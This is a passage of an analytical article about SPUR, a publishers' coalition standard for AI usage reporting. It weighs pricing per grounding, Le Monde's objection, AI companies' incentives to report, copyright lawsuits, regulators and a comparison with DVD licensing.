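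A price per grounding also gives the AI company a reason to lower the count. It could load fewer articles for each answer, or choose a free source over one that costs a cent. Both are legitimate ways to save money, unlike under-reporting, which would also reduce the publisher's income.

### What a grounding is worth

A flat rate of one cent per grounding would pay the same for using an article that took a reporter a year as for using a rewritten press release, even though the two aren't equally valuable.

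The ILC and Google both try to pay more for some uses than for others. In an example from Guaglione's article that Deck (2026) quoted for Nieman Lab, an AI product that uses an article to check a fact might owe less than one that displays detailed election results and credits AP. Google's pilot pays nothing for checking facts. According to the help document that Schwartz quotes, content has to influence the response while the model is generating it to qualify for payment, and a link that Google adds afterwards doesn't count either.

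If an article is linked below an answer but had no influence on it, SPUR's standard would record a cited event, but the publisher would get nothing from Google. The publisher might earn something under the ILC's rules, which give weight to credit. The same usage report can therefore lead to quite different payments, and choosing the weights is a commercial decision that more accurate counting won't settle.

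Abu-Fadel reports that Google's pilot also tends to pay more for niche subjects with less competing coverage, such as anime and gaming. This makes economic sense, because an AI company has no substitute for a local title if no one else sent a reporter to the court. If twenty outlets have the same story, the company can drop any one of them without making its answers worse, however many groundings that outlet had last month.

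An AI company that finds AP's price too high may be able to take even an exclusive AP story from a customer's site. AP's ability to charge for a grounding therefore depends partly on whether its customers block crawlers from companies that haven't paid. A count of groundings gives a publisher a much stronger negotiating position if the publisher can also prevent them.

Springer told Digiday that publishers could use the data as a starting point for licensing discussions. Abu-Fadel notes that this is different from working out what content is worth.

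### Le Monde's objection

Some publishers have already been paid without a shared standard for reporting usage. Le Monde's chief executive, Louis Dreyfus, signed deals with OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta that guarantee a minimum payment. Langer reports that at the Marseille congress in June 2026, Dreyfus asked why his company should join a coalition to "be on the passenger seat and pay fees".

The description is fairly accurate for an ordinary member, which pays a fee but doesn't get a founder's seat on the board. SPUR also publishes its standard openly, so even without joining, Le Monde could presumably ask for reports in SPUR's format in its next contracts.

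Buttle, who debated Dreyfus on stage in Marseille, gave Langer three replies. He first described Le Monde's agreement as "basically a risk mitigation deal from the other side", meaning that OpenAI was paying a publisher that might otherwise sue. This is plausible, since the New York Times was already suing OpenAI. But Le Monde still gets the money, and the explanation creates a problem for Buttle's own case. If OpenAI pays to avoid a lawsuit, the price depends on how strong the lawsuit would be, and evidence of how often ChatGPT uses Le Monde's articles may not change it much. If Buttle is right, Le Monde shouldn't count on a renewal, because a court victory for AI companies could remove most of the reason to pay.

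Buttle also argued that AI companies would use Le Monde's content whether or not Dreyfus signed, so the deal "gives the illusion of control". This is an overstatement, because a contract can limit what a company does and give the publisher grounds to sue if it exceeds those limits. His argument is stronger if he means that Le Monde can't see whether the company keeps to the limits. Usage reports would help with that, as far as Le Monde could trust them, but SPUR membership wouldn't provide them. Le Monde would still have to persuade OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta to send them.

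Finally, Buttle told publishers to take the money from AI companies and join SPUR as well. The Financial Times and the Guardian both have deals with OpenAI and belong to SPUR, so a publisher can do both. This is his best reply, but it only removes a reason not to join. Both publishers are also founders with seats on the board, so they are a poor guide to what Le Monde would get by joining without one. AP, whose decision Langer calls a strong endorsement of SPUR, is also a poor guide.

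The case for joining rests more on what publishers could achieve together. If SPUR's definitions become normal in licences, Le Monde will have to accept them and might prefer to have influenced them. A larger coalition should also find it easier to get AI companies to report. But every publisher benefits from that whether or not it pays a fee, so each has some reason to let the others pay.

The industry's history gives Dreyfus some support. Alessandro De Zanche, a consultant and former News UK executive, told Digiday that publishers' earlier advertising alliances became just one of dozens of sales channels. He thinks SPUR may do better because it is built around permission instead of price, and because it involves lawyers, editors and chief executives, whereas advertising technology staff ran the earlier alliances.

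### When the money might come

Forecasts of licensing revenue come mostly from people with an interest in it. Cosmin Ene, who advocates payment per use and promotes RSL, gave a fairly cautious forecast for someone in his position. He told Langer in July 2026 that he expected no meaningful revenue for 12 to 24 months, which means the summer of 2027 at the earliest.

The analytics firm Mather Economics is much more optimistic. It estimated in November that collective licensing could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue, and that within three years the market could be larger than display advertising in the United States. Guaglione reports that Mather based these estimates on the current revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic and on a model that includes scaling laws for training data, which describe how models improve as developers train them on more text.

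This seems a weak basis for predicting what publishers will earn from retrieval. A model of what training data contributes is of little use for estimating the value of a grounding, and SPUR's five events don't include training. Mather's range is also an estimate of what licensing could generate, and AI companies haven't agreed to pay anything close to that.

Buttle gives no date because, he told Langer, too much depends on how the market forms. He said a US court ruling that sets a precedent on retrieval-augmented generation would speed everything up. If a ruling in publishers' favour made it legally expensive to use articles this way without a licence, AI companies would find it cheaper to pay, which he said was "likely to force a licensing market into existence". A ruling that AI companies may ground answers in news articles without permission would probably push payments down, even if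 that use were counted accurately.

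## Whether AI companies have reason to report

SPUR's standard is voluntary, so without pressure from a court ruling, AI companies can decide for themselves whether to report. No AI company had committed to the standard when Abu-Fadel covered version 1.0 on 5 October 2026, and none appears to have done so by early December.

### Who has agreed to what

The companies that plan to build the standard into their products, TollBit, Redpine and MonetizationOS, are all intermediaries. Buttle told Langer that SPUR had deliberately started with companies that connect publishers and AI developers, and would approach the developers afterwards. He reported "super interesting conversations with the largest players" but wouldn't name them.

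Intermediaries make money from licensing, so they were likely to sign up first. But they mostly see fetches, so even if all three send perfect reports, publishers will learn almost nothing about groundings until the AI developers join.

When SPUR released version 1.0, it also announced a Licensing Advisory Board and invited five of the largest AI companies to join. Springer expected about 20 members and a first meeting in October. The table combines the replies that Digiday received, as Abu-Fadel reports them, with earlier contacts described by the Independent Media Association and Digiday:

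| Company | Earlier contact with SPUR | Reply about the board by early October |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Discussions over the summer | It "frequently" engages with SPUR and other associations |
| OpenAI | Discussions over the summer | None |
| Anthropic | Discussions over the summer | None |
| Microsoft | Attended a feedback event in London | None |
| Meta | None reported | None |

Google replied politely but committed to nothing. The discussions may not have made much progress either. "By no means did OpenAI come and comment on our standard," Springer said, though he added that the company knew about it. None of the five appears to have since announced joining the board. SPUR also plans pilots with technology and AI companies, but Springer did not name them.

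A seat on the board would not commit a company to the standard. SPUR's announcement, quoted by Sweeting, says the board exists so that the market's technical standards are "shaped and agreed by the ecosystem that will run on them". The board partly answers the complaint that publishers wrote the rules alone, but it only advises, and publishers still control SPUR. An AI company might accept a seat just to monitor the standard or argue for a weaker one.

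### Reports on the companies' own terms

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have started to offer usage figures of their own. Google's Search Console counts how often a site's pages appear in AI search features. A similar report in Microsoft's Bing Webmaster Tools, released as a preview in February 2026, counts how often Copilot and Bing's AI summaries cite a site. OpenAI adds a label to links in ChatGPT's search answers so a publisher's analytics software can recognise visits from ChatGPT.

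These figures roughly correspond to SPUR's presented, cited and engaged events. They leave out uncredited groundings.

A company that designs its own report can leave out whatever it doesn't want to disclose and still tell publishers and regulators that it is already transparent. This gives it a reason to avoid SPUR's format. But it has already built much of the software for counting, so switching formats would be fairly easy.

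### SPUR's argument

SPUR's leaders have given several reasons why AI companies will eventually report. Put together, they make an argument with four premises:

1. AI products need current, reliable news.
2. Publishers can withhold it.
3. Publishers will act together.
4. Reporting costs an AI company less than losing access or fighting lawsuits.

Buttle told Langer in an interview that companies that refuse to report will probably lose access to "the most valuable IP on the internet". He also argues on moral grounds that because publishers pay for the journalism, they should be told who uses it and be able to choose where it appears and what it costs.

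The moral argument may well persuade legislators, but it has had little effect on AI companies so far. A. G. Sulzberger, publisher of the New York Times, told the Marseille congress that these companies pay handsomely for talent, computing power and energy but take their data without consent or payment, according to The Audiencers' *Inside WAN-IFRA Marseille 2026* (2026). He was exaggerating a little, since his own newspaper sells content to Amazon. Still, companies that pay for data have usually had a commercial or legal reason.

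### The need for current news

SPUR launched version 1.0 with the message that "AI companies depend on original news", which Granger put in his headline. This is plainly true for questions about current events. AI companies are also willing to pay for some news. OpenAI has signed around 20 deals with publishers, Tobitt reports, and Google takes a live feed from AP.

But news questions may not matter much to an AI company's income. Madhav Chinnappa, who used to manage Google's relations with news publishers, told a webinar that "news is not a revenue driver" and is therefore "pretty far down" the platforms' list of priorities, according to WAN-IFRA's *We don't want to sleepwalk into this* (2026). He was arguing for publishers to work together, so he had no reason to play down the value of news. If customers pay for an assistant mainly because it writes code, few of them will leave because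 of mediocre answers about politics.

OpenAI's public position is consistent with this. When asked in Marseille whether the company would share ChatGPT's advertising revenue with publishers, Varun Shetty, its vice president of media partnerships, said "Not at this point", according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Exec Says Ad Revenue Won't Be Shared With Publishers*. He didn't regard traffic as the "core value" for publishers either, and the benefits he named don't include payment for use. According to Press Gazette, he pointed to what OpenAI would learn about the sources its users prefer, and to OpenAI technology that publishers can use in their own work and products.

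SPUR's best reply is probably that a false answer about an election or a war can badly hurt an AI company's reputation, even if news questions bring in little revenue. Alessandro De Zanche made a related point to Digiday, saying that AI companies already have plenty of text, so publishers' selling points are accuracy, provenance and reliability.

This is a good reason for an AI company to license some reliable news, but it doesn't need news from all of SPUR's members. If it has AP and Reuters, it can answer most questions about world events without a third agency.

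### Withholding the news

A threat to withhold articles has little force while AI companies can get them cheaply from scraping services, or from grounding services, which search the web and return text ready for a model to use. Digiday says SPUR will have to shift as much activity as possible from these services to licensed channels.

SPUR has begun to test how well publishers can defend their sites. The Independent Media Association reported in August that SPUR had completed its first exercises against scraping and crawling tools, and that members would receive a report on trends and recommendations. Buttle told Digiday that SPUR also planned a public version, and that he wanted to "call out" businesses that have built a commercial model on infringing publishers' rights.

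The defences can be useful without stopping every scraper, because a licence becomes more attractive if scraping is slower, less reliable and more expensive. They should work best for breaking news, since a copy that arrives three hours late is worth much less. For older articles, a scraper needs to succeed only once, and the AI company can then use the stored copy indefinitely.

Buttle, speaking to the Reuters Institute in a personal capacity, compared publishers with the music industry, which made its work harder to use without payment. He thinks news should also move away from a "permissive access model". The comparison somewhat overstates publishers' leverage. Someone who wants a particular song won't accept a different one, but an AI product can often get the same facts from another newspaper, since copyright protects a reporter's wording and not the facts.

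Publishers also seem to doubt that technical defences will be enough. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news* that around 300 of them urged the US Congress in September to ban stealth bots, which are AI crawlers that hide what they are.

Google is a special case because publishers need it to reach readers. In July, Digiday noted that more publishers were talking about cutting off Google's crawlers but that "dependence on search still holds most back". The Audiencers reports Sulzberger's figure that rival AI models send 96% less referral traffic than a Google search. A publisher can block OpenAI without losing many visits, but it could lose a large part of its audience by blocking Google entirely.

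The opt-out that Britain's competition regulator required Google to offer should help. But if a newspaper opts out and its competitors don't, Google can still use the competitors' articles to put an AI answer above the newspaper's link, and the newspaper may lose the click anyway. Opting out would have much more effect if most publishers covering a story did it.

The claim that publishers can withhold their news seems the weakest part of SPUR's argument at present. It is also the part that better technology or a change in the law could strengthen fastest.

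### Acting together

According to Digiday, SPUR reasons that no single publisher can force OpenAI or Google to accept its terms, but that dozens might if they acted together on blocking, telemetry and licensing. Scott Messer, a media consultant, told Digiday that "a divided set of publishers cannot battle the forces of LLMs". In *AI, journalism and the uncertain future of the public square*, Sulzberger called his own profession "too quiet, too passive and too fragmented".

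Publishers' advertising alliances never gave them much leverage, because advertisers could buy from many other places. According to Tobitt, Dreyfus of Le Monde argued in Marseille that collective action can make a company "less agile, less powerful" because it dilutes responsibility.

Separate deals also make it hard for publishers to threaten an AI company with a loss of access. Until their contracts with OpenAI end, the Guardian and the Financial Times presumably can't withhold the content they have licensed to it. If other publishers refused to license their articles, OpenAI could still use the ones it had licensed, and could offer one or two of the holdouts a generous price. SPUR couldn't stop them from accepting, because it treats licensing as each owner's choice.

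Some publishers may also have divided interests. Columbia Journalism Review points out that CBS News and the Washington Post have owners whose wealth comes partly from the AI economy.

The Guardian's Douglas McCabe replied to doubts of this kind that publishers need to agree only on "first principles". His reply is fairly convincing, because asking for a contract clause is much easier than joining a boycott. If AP, the Guardian, the Financial Times and the New York Times each asked for SPUR's reports whenever a licence came up for renewal, an AI company would face the same request repeatedly without any publisher cutting off its access. The separate deals could then help the standard spread.

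Competition law also makes a contract clause safer than a boycott. In the United States, the EU and Britain, competing companies generally can't agree on prices or jointly refuse to deal with a customer. They have much more freedom to write a technical standard together, particularly if it is open to anyone and voluntary. SPUR reduces its legal risk by leaving prices and contracts to its members.

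An agreement among 80 publishers to block every AI company that didn't report would be much riskier, even though each publisher could lawfully do so alone. Members of the US Congress have proposed an exemption, the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, that would let publishers bargain jointly with the largest platforms, but earlier versions failed to pass. The advisory board also needs some care, because it would bring competing sellers and competing buyers into the same meetings.

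### The cost of reporting

Sending the reports shouldn't cost a large AI company much. Under the SPUR Coalition's draft, the company would report individual events in real time. This takes some engineering, but the events already happen inside the company's own software. SPUR is also developing tools to reduce the work.

The more serious cost to AI companies is that publishers would use the figures to charge for each use. Buttle told Tobitt that usage "needs to be the fundamental unit of value in the market", as impressions are in online advertising. He warned that if publishers charged for each scrape instead, they would probably lose money, because AI companies increasingly rely on stored copies. An AI company would therefore save money if publishers charged for each scrape, which gives it a reason not to supply the count they would need to charge for each use.

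Reports could also hurt a company in court. Under US copyright law, a court can award between $750 and $30,000 for each registered work that a company infringed, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Repeated use of the same article doesn't increase the award, but a report would give the publisher a list of the articles the company had used. A company is therefore unlikely to send voluntary reports to publishers it has no licence from, and those publishers have the least information now.

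An invented example shows how much depends on the law. An AI company can license a group of publishers' articles, with usage reports, for $6 million a year. Otherwise, it can pay a scraping service $1 million a year and risk a lawsuit that would cost it $60 million if it lost:

| Annual figures | Law unsettled | After a ruling for publishers | After a ruling for AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing a lawsuit | 5% | 25% | 0% |
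| Expected damages | $3 million | $15 million | $0 |
| Scraping service | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Total without a licence | $4 million | $16 million | $1 million |
| Licence with reports | $6 million | $6 million | $6 million |

With these numbers, the licence is cheaper only after a ruling for publishers. If better defences raised the cost of scraping from $1 million to $4 million, the company would prefer the licence even while the law was unsettled.

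The table leaves out a third choice, a licence with a fixed fee and no reports, roughly like the early deals. Such a licence would protect the company from the lawsuit just as well. Legal pressure can push AI companies to pay, but publishers would still have to insist on the reports.

### Lawsuits

OpenAI has about as many active lawsuits from publishers as it has deals with them, according to Tobitt. The oldest major lawsuit, which the New York Times filed in December 2023, had not reached trial as of October 2026. The newspaper sued Perplexity two years after it sued OpenAI. The Perplexity case is more likely to test retrieval directly, because the company's main product searches the web and writes answers from what it finds.

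USA Today Co. and several of its newspapers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in early October 2026. The Straits Times, which carried the Reuters report, presents the case as part of publishers' efforts to stop AI companies from training models on their work without permission. If the courts rule only on training, they will leave open whether an AI company may fetch an article and use it to write an answer.

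In an early decision about retrieval, a federal judge in New York ruled in November 2025 that a group of publishers, including the Guardian and The Atlantic, could proceed with claims against the AI company Cohere. The publishers argued that Cohere's system produced summaries close enough to their articles to replace them. The judge found the claims plausible enough to continue but did not decide whether Cohere had infringed copyright.

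The US government has given publishers less encouragement. Stanciuc reports that the Justice Department sided with OpenAI in one case, arguing that training on publishers' work can be fair use, an exception to copyright. The argument is about training, and courts don't have to accept it, but it makes federal pressure on AI companies to license news look unlikely.

Sweeting suggests that fear of liability could lead AI companies to cooperate, and mentions Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, the largest ever for copyright infringement. Anthropic agreed to pay about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training on the books was fair use but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not.

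The case therefore shows that a company can owe a great deal of money because of how it obtained its copies, but it did not establish that AI companies have to pay for training. It also did not involve news or retrieval. Publishers might try a similar argument if AI companies evaded a paywall to get their articles, though courts may treat a scraped web page quite differently from a pirated book.

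The sum has made investors pay attention. Sweeting cites media reports that a draft prospectus for Anthropic's share offering ran to more than 250 pages, and that nearly a third of it was about risks, with legal liability prominent among them.

### Regulators

Regulators can act without waiting for a copyright ruling, but so far they have mostly dealt with one company at a time. Britain's opt-out gives publishers more control over how Google uses their work, but it does not give them a count of groundings.

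On 9 December 2025, the European Commission opened a formal antitrust investigation into how Google uses publishers' content for AI, Rijo reports. The Commission is examining whether Google has abused a dominant position. A decision against Google could change the terms on which Google uses news, but it wouldn't bind OpenAI or Anthropic.

In October 2026, the European Publishers Council, whose complaint had preceded that investigation, asked the Commission to halt Meta's new crawling terms before they took effect on 20 November. Meta had removed the word "train" from the terms, but the council argued that they still allowed training and AI-generated answers.

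Of these regulators, France's has come closest to what SPUR wants. In July it ordered Meta to give publishers remuneration data that they couldn't get by negotiating. But that was a single disclosure in a dispute over payment, and SPUR wants a continuous report. The press alliance APIG, one of the groups behind the Meta case, filed a complaint against Google on 11 August, 20 days after Google introduced AI Overviews and AI Mode in France.

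The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The summary doesn't cover how often a product later grounds its answers in a particular article.

In late October, seven publishers' groups from Europe and Canada, which also backed SPUR's standard, asked the EU and Canada to include in the declaration of their Montreal summit on 29 and 30 October a "firm commitment" to conditions that support independent media. In their statement, the groups called AI summaries in search engines the most immediate challenge, but they named no company and proposed no legal text. A summit declaration is a political statement, so even one that included the commitment would not oblige an AI company to report usage.

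A law could require SPUR's format, or one like it. Sweeting is doubtful, because attempts to mandate particular technical standards have not had much success. A law that required companies to disclose their use of news but left the format open might be easier to pass, and SPUR's standard would then be a convenient way to comply.

### The comparison with DVDs

Sweeting compares SPUR's project with the DVD, which he considers the one notable case of a copyright industry controlling the technology that played its work. Film discs were encrypted, and Hollywood studios controlled the licence for the encryption system. Manufacturers had to sign the licence if they wanted their players to show Hollywood films, which let the studios dictate what the players could do.

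SPUR wants a similar arrangement, in which an AI company that needs good journalism would have to accept a licence that requires reports. But the studios had two large advantages. Nobody could play an encrypted disc without a key, whereas most news articles are readable in any web browser. There were also only a handful of major studios, and no manufacturer could sell many players without their films.

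Timing also matters, as Sweeting stresses. The studios, led by Warner Bros., developed and launched the DVD with mostly Japanese manufacturers, and both sides needed the format to succeed to make money from it. AI companies already have products and users, and Sweeting asks whether SPUR's efforts are "too little, too late". The advisory board would bring news organizations and AI companies together only after the AI companies have built their businesses.

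The history of DVD encryption is more encouraging for publishers. Even weak encryption was enough to control large companies because breaking it carried a legal penalty. Although programmers broke it fairly quickly and people copied films and shared them online, established manufacturers kept to the licence. US law prohibited the sale of tools for getting around the encryption, and in 2009 a court stopped the software company RealNetworks from selling a program that copied DVDs.

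Publishers could benefit in the same way if Congress banned stealth bots or a court made unlicensed retrieval expensive. Small scrapers would probably carry on, but a company such as Google or Microsoft would have a strong reason to stop buying from them.
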